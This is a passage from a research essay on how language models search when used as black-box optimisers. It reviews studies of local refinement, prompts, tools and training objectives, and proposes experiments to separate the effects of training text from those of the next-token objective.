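| Mixtral 8x7B | 1,606 | 1,901 |
| Starling-LM 7B | 1,401 | 7,659 |
| Mistral 7B | 2,551 | 19,653 |

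Leaving the magnets alone gave an average error of 1,967, so a model with a higher error made the beam worse. Bayesian optimisation reached 100. These models are all old now, and the results varied widely from run to run. Some runs ended early because the model didn't answer in the required format. Even so, when the prompt described a function, the three OpenAI models did much better and several small open models did much worse.

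Kaiser and colleagues measured the quality of the result, not how close each proposal lay to the best point, but their prompts show how wording can encourage local moves. The accelerator prompts included a preference for "smooth changes" from the last settings. In the sample reply they print, the reason given for keeping the steering magnets near their last values is "for smoothness", which comes straight from the prompt. The reply does not mention gradients.

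The minimisation prompt encouraged local moves differently, by sorting past attempts from worst to best. In the printed example, the first magnet goes from −13.50 to −13.25 and the second from −9.00 to −8.85 as the function's value falls from 2.37 to 2.28. The obvious next line starts with −13.00 and −8.70. Although that line would look like a careful step downhill, a model could write it without any theory of optimisation.

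### Separate strategies and tools

A prompt can also have the model choose a strategy before it proposes a point. Almasi and colleagues compared two ways of running Llama 3.3 70B with 30 trials per problem. In one, the model chose a strategy and a point in a single reply. In the other, it divided its priorities among four criteria in one call, then proposed a point to match in a second. One criterion was exploitation, which the prompt defined as searching close to the best parameters so far. The other three were kinds of exploration.

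Splitting the job between two calls made the search steadier. On a robot-pushing task, the two-call version beat the single-call one and performed nearly as well as Bayesian optimisation. It did less well on the Rosenbrock function, a standard test with a long, narrow, curved valley, where a good optimiser makes slow but steady progress along the floor. The model began by favouring exploitation, but treated the slow progress as a sign that it was stuck and shifted towards exploration, so it no longer took the small, precise steps that the valley required.

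So a language model can explore, and even explore too much, when the prompt offers exploration as an option. This makes it less likely that the next-token objective or the training text fixes how a model searches. However, the experiment covered only three problems and one model, and the prompt supplied the vocabulary of exploration.

Tools change the results further. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on black-box problems in two settings. In the direct setting, the model read the history and wrote the next point, as in Redko and colleagues' experiments. In the agentic setting, it could also write and run Python code and inspect the state of the search before submitting anything. The score combines the quality of the best point over the whole search with its quality at the end, and higher is better.

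On BBOB functions, the model scored 0.460 in the direct setting, slightly worse than CMA-ES at 0.484, and 0.661 as an agent, which was clearly better. Random search scored 0.216. The model's weights were the same in both settings, so the difference came from the setting. The model also did better as an agent on the other four kinds of problem.

On a chip-design task, the agent fitted a linear formula to the layouts it had already tried, used the formula to construct a new layout, and then refined that layout. None of the published black-box excerpts contain such a step. Fitting a linear formula amounts to estimating a slope in every direction, so here a language model calculated something like a gradient instead of only naming a method that uses one. Its search was still partly local.

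Tools do not help every model equally. Chen, Tan and colleagues also gave seven models one BBOB task each in the agentic setting. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.664, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the models in Redko and colleagues' experiments, scored 0.159. One task is weak evidence about either model, but the scores suggest that access to code is not enough to produce a good search.

The amount of information in the prompt also affected scores. On six practical problems, agents scored 0.465 on average when the prompt hid what the variables meant and 0.595 when it explained them. Redko and colleagues' unnamed functions resemble the problems with hidden meanings.

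### When small steps pay off

Local refinement may simply be a good choice. The earlier example function, $(x-0.3)^2+4(y-0.6)^2$, shows why. The points with a value below $v$ form an ellipse with an area of

$$\pi\cdot\sqrt{v}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{v}}{2}=\frac{\pi v}{2}.$$

When the best value so far is 0.08, this ellipse covers 12.6% of the unit square, so a random guess has about a one in eight chance of doing better. When the best value is 0.0008, the chance is about one in 800. In both cases, a sufficiently short step in a random direction from the best point finds a better value nearly half the time. Searching near the best point therefore becomes more useful relative to random guessing as the search approaches the minimum, provided it has found the right valley.

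Optimisers with good mathematical foundations also use this fact. TuRBO, a version of Bayesian optimisation, concentrates on a region around its best point, expanding the region after successes and shrinking it after failures. In Chen, Tan and colleagues' tests on BBOB functions, it scored 0.592, compared with 0.497 for a standard version that considers the whole space.

But language models are not necessarily good at local search. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) includes tests of GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.5 on four BBOB functions, with prompts in the style of OPRO. The models did worse than classical methods and fell further behind as the number of dimensions grew. They stopped improving early even on the ten-dimensional Sphere function, a round bowl with a single minimum. Estimating the slope there would take 11 trials, and one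 step of the right length would then almost reach the bottom. So these models were probably not doing gradient descent competently.

In another test from the survey, the language model controlled only the step size, while a simple program took a random step from the best point and kept the result if it was better. This worked much better than having the model write out the coordinates. Local search was therefore useful in both tests, but the models needed a program to carry it out well.

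### Do better optimisers refine more?

*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers the strongest evidence that local refinement is useful. The researchers tested 15 language models on eight tasks, including planning short routes through 30 or 60 cities, improving prompts, finding equations that fit data, and writing rules for packing boxes. In each of 30 rounds, a program gave the model some of the best solutions so far as parents, and the model wrote ten new ones.

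The researchers measured how often a new solution beat its parents, which they call the local refinement rate, and how far it was from them. A refinement rate one standard deviation higher went with a final result 0.53 standard deviations better, after adjusting for how well the model solved the task without any search. More novel solutions did not lead to better results overall, and novelty helped only when the search was already concentrated in a small region.

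In some runs, they also had a model with a low refinement rate write a share of the new solutions, although it was about as good as the main model at solving the task in one attempt. As that share grew, the final results got worse on the route-planning and packing tasks. The effect was weaker and less consistent for prompts.

However, the refinement rate is close to a measure of success. A model that often improves on its parent solutions will tend to finish with a better one, so the correlation is not surprising. The distance between parents and new solutions is a better measure of how locally a model searches. Larger distances were associated with worse results, but the association disappeared once Zhang and colleagues controlled for the refinement rate. Results depended on whether the changes worked, and small changes probably worked more often.

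The set-up also favoured refinement. The program chose parents only from the top fifth of solutions, so the model never had to decide where to search. Zhang and colleagues describe refinement as a property of the model, prompt and decoding settings together. Mixing in a second model may have changed more than the refinement rate. Most of the tasks also had a meaning that the model could use.

### Greedy acceptance and greedy proposals

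Li (2026), in *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, asked whether a language model needs help to escape from a poor solution. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed changes to a solution, and a simple rule decided whether to keep them. The greedy rule kept only improvements. Simulated annealing, a classical alternative, also accepted some changes for the worse, with probability

$$P=\exp\left(\frac{M(\theta')-M(\theta)}{T}\right),$$

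where $M(\theta)$ is the score of the current solution, $M(\theta')$ is the lower score of the new one, and the temperature $T$ falls over time. This temperature is unrelated to the one used in generating text. In a task on diagnosing breast cancer, the starting temperature was 0.054. A new set of rules that misclassified one more of the 114 validation cases had a chance of about 85% of replacing the old one in the first round.

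Accepting worse solutions didn't help. On the cancer task, the greedy rule reached an average accuracy of 95.9%, against 94.1% for annealing, and needed half as many rounds. On a task of tuning a program to predict people's incomes, the two rules scored almost the same, 0.9314 and 0.9313 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but annealing used about twice as many evaluations.

"Greedy" here refers only to the rule for keeping solutions, not to how far the model's proposals lay from the current one. Most of the improvement came in the first round, when Claude often changed several settings at once. Two of the three runs on an image-classification task ended with the same 16 settings. Li argues that the model's proposals cluster in a conventional region that contains roughly one good solution, so the search has no worse local optimum to escape.

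That explanation depends on background knowledge about the task, so it does not apply to an unnamed function. The clustering also had a drawback. On the income task, CMA-ES found an unusual configuration that no version of the language-model system proposed, and it scored as well as the best greedy run. Li ran each method only three times and compared the two rules on only two tasks. He also could not rule out that the model had memorised good settings from its training data.

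### Why a useful habit can have several origins

A model's weights do not change while it searches, so success on one function can't make it more likely to refine locally on the next. The usefulness of local search can affect its proposals only through training or through its reasoning about the current problem. People may have written about local refinement because it worked for them, and the model may have learned it from their text. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened this tendency because local refinement earned rewards. Or the model may propose points near the best one because it infers that they are promising. On a function where small steps work, all three explanations predict the same proposals.

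Models that search locally out of a habit learned from text should keep doing so when small steps fail, whereas models that do so because it seems to be working should switch to something else. On the Physical problems, where good solutions are isolated, the models searched even more narrowly than on the Functions problems, which looks more like a fixed habit than a response to the problem. But they were still finding small improvements near the end of their budget, so the results may never have clearly favoured a change. Llama did turn to exploration when progress slowed on the Rosenbrock function, but the prompt there included an instruction to reconsider its priorities on every trial.

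## Experiments that would separate the explanations

To separate the effect of the next-token objective from that of optimisation text in the training data, researchers would have to change one while keeping the other fixed. That means training models from scratch, which costs far more than prompting existing ones, but recent projects on other subjects have made similar comparisons at a manageable cost. Cheaper tests on existing models can answer part of the question.

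### Three outcomes to measure

The probe with ten random points is a good basis for these tests, because the experimenter controls the history and can repeat the probe on many functions. Each answer provides three measurements:

- *Naming:* whether the written reasoning mentions gradients, and whether it mentions any other method.
- *Locality:* whether the proposal lies within 0.1 of the best point in the unit square. A random proposal would do so at most about 3% of the time, because a circle of that radius has an area of 0.031.
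- *Alignment:* whether the step from the best point goes down the slope.

With $\hat g$ for the slope estimated from the values in the prompt, the alignment is

$$A=\frac{-\hat g\cdot(x_{\text{new}}-x_{\text{best}})}{\lVert\hat g\rVert\,\lVert x_{\text{new}}-x_{\text{best}}\rVert}.$$

It equals 1 for a step straight down the estimated slope and averages 0 for steps in random directions.

Scattered points on a bumpy function give a poor estimate of the slope, so the alignment test needs some points clustered around the best one. But a cluster makes the history look like a local search, which might make the model more likely to continue one. The tests for locality and alignment therefore need separate histories.

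A model that tends to propose numbers near the middle of the range would appear to search locally whenever the best point happened to be there. Permuting the feedback values among the points controls for this, because a model that is searching locally should then propose numbers near whichever point now has the lowest value.

### Two objectives and two corpora

The central experiment has four kinds of model. Half of them train on the next-token objective and half on a different one. Within each half, some train on a full corpus and others on the same corpus without its optimisation text. The possible causes of local search predict different patterns:

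| Cause of local proposals | Next-token, text kept | Next-token, text removed | Other objective, text kept | Other objective, text removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next-token objective | Local | Local | Broad | Broad |
| Optimisation text | Local | Broad | Local | Broad |
| Either is enough | Local | Local | Local | Broad |
| Both are necessary | Local | Broad | Broad | Broad |
| Neither, for example the prompt | Local | Local | Local | Local |

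Real results would be percentages, and more than one cause could contribute.

Models trained without the text should rarely use the word "gradient", whichever explanation is correct. If the word stays common, the filter probably missed some of the text. The word's frequency can therefore be used to check the filter, but not to identify the cause of the proposals.

Filtering might stop next-token models from using the word while their proposals stay local. That outcome would show that the words and the proposals have at least partly different sources. It would not be enough to show that the objective is responsible, because three of the five rows predict it, and only results from the models trained on the other objective could distinguish those rows. If those models also searched locally when trained without the optimisation text, the likely causes would be the prompt, the usefulness of small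 steps, or text that no reasonable filter would remove, such as advice on adjusting a recipe or tuning a guitar a little at a time.

Alignment tests the stronger claim that models learn from text how to carry out gradient descent. If they do, alignment should be high in models trained on the full corpus and lower in those trained on the filtered one. If it is near zero even with the full corpus, these models are doing only local search, and there is no gradient descent to explain.

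### Removing one subject from a corpus

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues applied this kind of filtering to biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on the subject. Their stronger filter dropped every document containing two or more terms from a list of 6,178, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the subject fell from 52.8% to 39.9% (guessing gives 25%). Average scores on general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point.

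In a test that included ordinary web pages, the list of terms caught 98% of the documents on the subject, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were about that subject. A list for optimisation would also flag many irrelevant documents, since "gradient" occurs in texts about temperature, colour and hills.

An experiment that filters optimisation text out of the training data needs a control that filters out unrelated code and mathematics instead. Aryabumi and colleagues found that code in the training data affects reasoning on tasks that contain no code, so deleting a lot of technical text might make a model worse with numbers in general. A model that can't compare decimals will miss the best point and propose something elsewhere, which would look like broad search. The control corpus should lose the same number of tokens, from documents of similar length and quality on subjects such as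 sorting or geometry. Only a difference between the two filtered models would count as an effect of optimisation text. Each model should also pass a simple test of comparing numbers, such as naming the lowest of ten values.

In the final stage of training with their weaker filter, O'Brien and colleagues also replaced the removed documents with others that contained listed terms but that a classifier had judged off-topic. The same technique would be useful here, because replacing tutorials on gradient descent with pages about temperature gradients would keep the word "gradient" common while removing explanations of the method.

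Filtering can also work on single tokens. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights while trying to preserve biology. They used two to eight H200 GPUs. When they replaced medical tokens with a placeholder, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was much less effective, with the equivalent fraction at about 1/30.

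They also tried leaving the medical tokens in place but not training the model to predict them. If this were done only for the word "gradient", the model would still process all the training text about gradient descent but would never be trained to produce that word. If it proposed the same points as an ordinary model, learning to write the word would not be necessary for local search.

Small leaks could spoil the filtering. Rathi and Radford point to GPT-2, which learned some French from fragments inside English documents. A sentence about gradient descent in an article on another subject could similarly teach a model the vocabulary. A model also needs some instruction tuning before it will write out its reasoning, and the tuning examples may reintroduce gradients if an existing language model wrote them. The prompt should not name any method, because O'Brien and colleagues found that their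 filtered models could still use information about the missing subject when it was in the prompt.

### Choosing the other objective

Masked diffusion is the most practical alternative to next-token training. It hides a random share of the tokens in each text, and the model learns to predict them from the remaining tokens on both sides.

Comparing diffusion training with next-token training would test whether predicting from left to right makes search greedy. Diffusion training gives a model no more credit than next-token training does for a trial that reveals something useful, so the comparison would not test the broader argument that imitation never rewards exploration. Testing that argument would require an objective that scores whole searches, which would directly train the model to search.

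Models trained on the same text can also differ in skill. Wang, He and colleagues trained about 1,700 models on one corpus for *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026). Diffusion over the full sequence needed 12.8 times as much computing power as next-token training to predict text equally well. At the largest fitted budget, $10^{20}$ operations, their curves give a loss of about 2.78 nats per token for diffusion and 2.38 for next-token training.

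At equal training budgets, the diffusion model would be the weaker one, and its proposals might be scattered because it uses the history poorly. Testing this would take little extra compute. The diffusion model could be compared with two next-token models, one trained on the same budget and one stopped early, when its loss matches the diffusion model's. If the diffusion model searched more broadly than both, a difference in skill would be a poor explanation for the broader search.

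Block diffusion needs less computing power but makes the test weaker. The model fills in the tokens within each block in any order, but it still writes the blocks from left to right. Wang and colleagues found that, in their most compute-efficient design, blocks of four tokens needed 3.0 times the computing power of next-token training, and blocks of 32 needed 7.8 times. A block of 32 could hold both coordinates of a proposal, but the model would still write a long chain of thought mostly from left to right.

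Comparing models after the same number of training steps can mislead, as one very small matched pair shows. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Vicentino, 2026) trained a next-token model and a masked diffusion model on 50 million tokens of simple stories for 20,000 steps. Of the next-token model's stories, 99.8% began with the same word, while 93.4% of the diffusion model's stories had a unique five-word opening. But the next-token model had begun to overfit by step 14,000, and the diffusion model was still improving at the end. If most of the training stories also begin with that word, the next-token model was the more accurate one.

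Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models for Black-Box Optimization*, probably come closest to testing the objective on optimisation itself. They gave LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights, ten designs with their scores and asked for better ones. For comparison, they prompted Llama 3, a next-token model of the same size, in the style of OPRO. Two tasks involved robot bodies and two involved short DNA sequences. The scores below are for the best of 128 candidates, on a scale where 1 is the best design in the full dataset:

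| Task | Llama 3 | LLaDA | LLaDA with tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot | 0.596 | 0.604 | 0.652 |
| D'Kitty robot | 0.878 | 0.892 | 0.942 |
| DNA, 8 letters | 0.778 | 0.798 | 0.876 |
| DNA, 10 letters | 0.499 | 0.503 | 0.642 |

Without tree search, LLaDA was slightly ahead on all four tasks, but the gaps were roughly within the variation between runs. Adding tree search made a much bigger difference. This is mild evidence against the idea that next-token training severely handicaps optimisation. We can learn little about local search from these results, because the two models had different training data and the scores do not measure how close the candidates were to the best example. Anyone with access to both models could measure that distance with the ten-point probe in an afternoon.

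### How many tasks and training runs

Suppose that 70% of proposals are local in one cell of the experiment and 50% in another, with 100 independent tasks in each. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{100}+\frac{0.5\times0.5}{100}}\approx 0.068,$$

so the gap of 0.20 is about three standard errors. The tasks are independent only if each function counts once. Five successive proposals on the same function would not count as five tasks, because each depends on the ones before it.

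To test whether both causes are necessary, researchers would have to check whether removing the text has a larger effect under one objective than under the other. That comparison uses all four cells and has about twice the variance of a two-cell comparison, so detecting a 20-point difference equally well would take around 200 tasks per cell.

Testing one trained model on more tasks measures that model's behaviour more precisely, but another model trained with the same objective and corpus might behave differently because its random starting weights and data order differed. In Izzo's comparison of repeated training runs, the Pythia models with 70 million weights differed more from one another, on average, than from the corpus.

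If the share of local proposals varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, one run per cell gives a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.0046+2\times0.1^2}\approx0.157.$$

The same gap of 0.20 is then 1.3 standard errors. Even unlimited tasks would reduce the standard error only to 0.141. Five training runs per cell, each with 100 new tasks, would reduce it to 0.070.

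Chan and Mora Jimenez faced a similar problem in their work on permuted feedback. They treated each of six experimental conditions, rather than each decision, as one observation. All six effects were positive, which would happen by chance one time in 64. With five pairs of training runs, differences all in the predicted direction would happen by chance one time in 32.

O'Brien and colleagues report enough detail to estimate roughly how much computation these experiments would take. One of their training runs took about 15,600 H100 GPU hours, or five days on 128 GPUs, and their compute contract for all the pretraining was $476,000. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation. At the speed they report, training a model with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens would take about 414 GPU hours. Two objectives and three corpora (including the control), with five runs of each combination,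 would make 30 models and take about 12,400 GPU hours, less than one of their runs. Training the diffusion models until they predicted text as well as the next-token models would take about 80,000 GPU hours for the diffusion models alone, if they still needed 12.8 times as much computation at that size.

The main doubt is whether such small models can do the task. Rathi and Radford found that their models below 1.8 billion weights were too weak to give useful results on multiple-choice tests. A pilot with one unfiltered model would show whether the model can find the lowest value in a list and propose a valid point. If it can't, the experiment needs larger models, and 30 runs at the scale O'Brien and colleagues used would take about 470,000 hours.

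### Open models at different stages of training

Researchers can test the effects of post-training without training a model themselves, because fully open models come with their training data and with checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at different stages. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) used three versions of OLMo-2 to follow the effects of post-training: the base model, the same model after instruction tuning, and the instruction-tuned model after further training on preferences. The stages described in *Olmo 3* (2025) also include reinforcement learning, both after instruction tuning and directly from the base model, which would help to separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of instruction tuning.

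If the base model's proposals were already as local as those of the later versions, post-training would not be necessary for local search. If they became local only after one of the later stages, that stage would be the likely cause. Neither result would separate the effect of the next-token objective from that of the training text, because pretraining combines both.

Base models are hard to compare with later versions because they continue documents and don't reliably follow requests. A few solved examples in the prompt would set the answer format, but the solutions in them might also teach the model how widely to search. All versions should therefore complete the same document, with examples that show only the format.

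Checkpoints saved during training offer a partial test of the training-data explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compared 25 pretraining checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 model with 12 from the next stage, mid-training. Pretraining ended at 3,896 billion tokens, and the mid-training checkpoints began only 5 billion tokens later. According to O'Brien and colleagues, mid-training emphasised mathematical text. If local proposals suddenly became more common at this stage, the text would be a more likely cause than the objective, which stayed the same. However, the developers chose that text to improve the model's numerical reasoning, so the change could reflect better arithmetic.

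Pythia allows a finer comparison because the order of its training data is public. Researchers can identify the documents a model was trained on between two checkpoints and count the ones about optimisation. But if the documents are well shuffled, every stretch of training will contain about the same share of optimisation text, which may leave little variation to study. The Pythia models are also small and old, and may fail the task altogether.

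### Fine-tuning on other searches

Meindl and colleagues showed that training a language model on a Bayesian optimiser's searches improves its results. Follow-up experiments still need to measure how widely the trained model searches and whether it still writes "gradient". They should also train a second copy of the model on an equal number of hill-climbing searches in the same format, because practice with the format alone could improve the results.

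If the first copy searched widely and the second locally, this would show that text can change the default while the objective stays the same. That would count against the claim that next-token training forces models to search greedily. It would not show that text produced the original habit, because enough fine-tuning can override a habit of any origin. If the retrained model searched widely but still described its moves as gradient steps, its descriptions would no longer match its proposals, as in the mixed outcome of the filtering experiment.

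This test needs little compute. *Training Diffusion Language Models for Black-Box Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted LLaDA to DNA design tasks in 1.5 hours on one H100 GPU. But its training examples show that data can easily encourage local search. The paper chose the designs in each prompt for their similarity to the target answer, which always scored higher than all of them. A model trained on such examples learns to propose a better design that resembles the ones it has seen. A test of exploration needs records that include trials far from the best point, even failed ones.

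### The same problem as a game

Another inexpensive test would pose the same problem without words such as "function", "loss", "step" and "optimise". The prompt could describe a machine with two dials and a display, and ask the player to make the displayed number as small as possible. The history would contain the same numbers as the one in the ordinary prompt.

If models search locally because the prompt resembles text about numerical optimisation, disguising the task should broaden their proposals as well as remove the word "gradient". If only the word disappeared, the local proposals would have to come from something the original and disguised prompts share, perhaps the next-token objective, the usefulness of small steps, or more general text about improving things. This test is therefore better at weakening the text explanation than at supporting a rival.

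Disguising the optimisation problem as a treasure hunt might encourage local moves for a new reason, because players of hot and cold stay near the warmest spot. Using several different disguises would reduce this risk. A capable model may also recognise the hidden problem and mention gradients anyway, and those answers should be grouped separately.

### Narrow valleys and edited reasoning

Testing models on narrow valleys instead of round bowls would show whether they follow the slope, because the steepest direction down and the direction to the minimum differ in a valley. Steps that closely match the steepest direction down, in valleys at many different angles, would be good evidence of gradient descent. Steps in no consistent direction would indicate local refinement. Steps straight to the minimum would suggest that the model had fitted a curved surface to the values. A quadratic function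 of two variables has six coefficients, so six well-placed trials are enough to calculate its minimum exactly. The history should contain fewer than six points to rule this out.

The Functions problems from Redko and colleagues are a poor choice for this test because each is the absolute value of a random expression. Where the expression changes sign, the function equals zero along a curve, and the slope jumps across it. These curves may also have helped the language models beat CMA-ES on those problems, since a search along a straight line can easily cross one.

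Testing a model on valleys can show how it searches, but not where it learned to search that way. High alignment would make the training text more important to the explanation, because the model must have learned the procedure somewhere. With low alignment, either explanation of local search could still be correct.

Changing the method named in the model's reasoning would test whether the stated strategy affects which points it proposes. An experimenter would stop the model after it names a method, replace "gradient descent" with "hill climbing" or "Bayesian optimisation", and let it continue. This is possible with gpt-oss-120b and the DeepSeek models because their weights are public. If the model still proposed the same points, the method's name would be only a label. If "Bayesian optimisation" led to distant points, the name would be influencing the search, and the text that supplied the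 vocabulary would be part of the explanation for both the model's description and its choice of points.

The cut has to come before the model mentions any coordinates, because those would determine the answer. An edited sentence may also change the model's output simply because the model would not have written it. Researchers could measure that effect by replacing the phrase with a close paraphrase, such as "following the slope".

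### Tracing and suppressing the idea of gradient descent

Influence functions could identify the training documents that raised the probability of the word "gradient" and, separately, those that raised the probability of coordinates near the best point. If the same tutorials on gradient descent ranked highly for both, optimisation text would be a likely source of both the description and the search. If the coordinates depended instead on tuning logs or hill-climbing code, the models probably learned the search and its description from different texts.

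An influence analysis could not rule out the next-token objective as the explanation, because everything a language model writes depends on some training text, and the analysis will always find documents that contributed. To confirm the analysis's estimates, researchers would have to remove the highest-ranked documents, retrain a small model and repeat the probe.

It is also possible to interfere with the idea of gradient descent inside a finished model. Researchers can average the network's activations over passages about gradient descent, subtract the average over passages about other optimisation methods, and scale the result to a vector $v$ of length 1. While the model works on the black-box problem, they then remove that direction from each activation $h$:

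$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v.$$

If the model uses the idea of gradient descent to search, its proposals should become less local, or at least follow the slope less closely. If the idea only affects how the model describes its search, its proposals should stay the same and only the word should disappear.

The vector may also represent something broader, such as calculus or small changes in general. Removing it could then damage the model's ability to read the history, and scattered proposals would again look like exploration. The experiment therefore needs the same check on finding the lowest value, and separate comparison runs that remove a random direction and a direction for an unrelated mathematical topic. Even a clean result would be evidence only about how the finished model works, because a model could have learned an internal idea of gradient descent under either objective, provided its training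 data contained the text.
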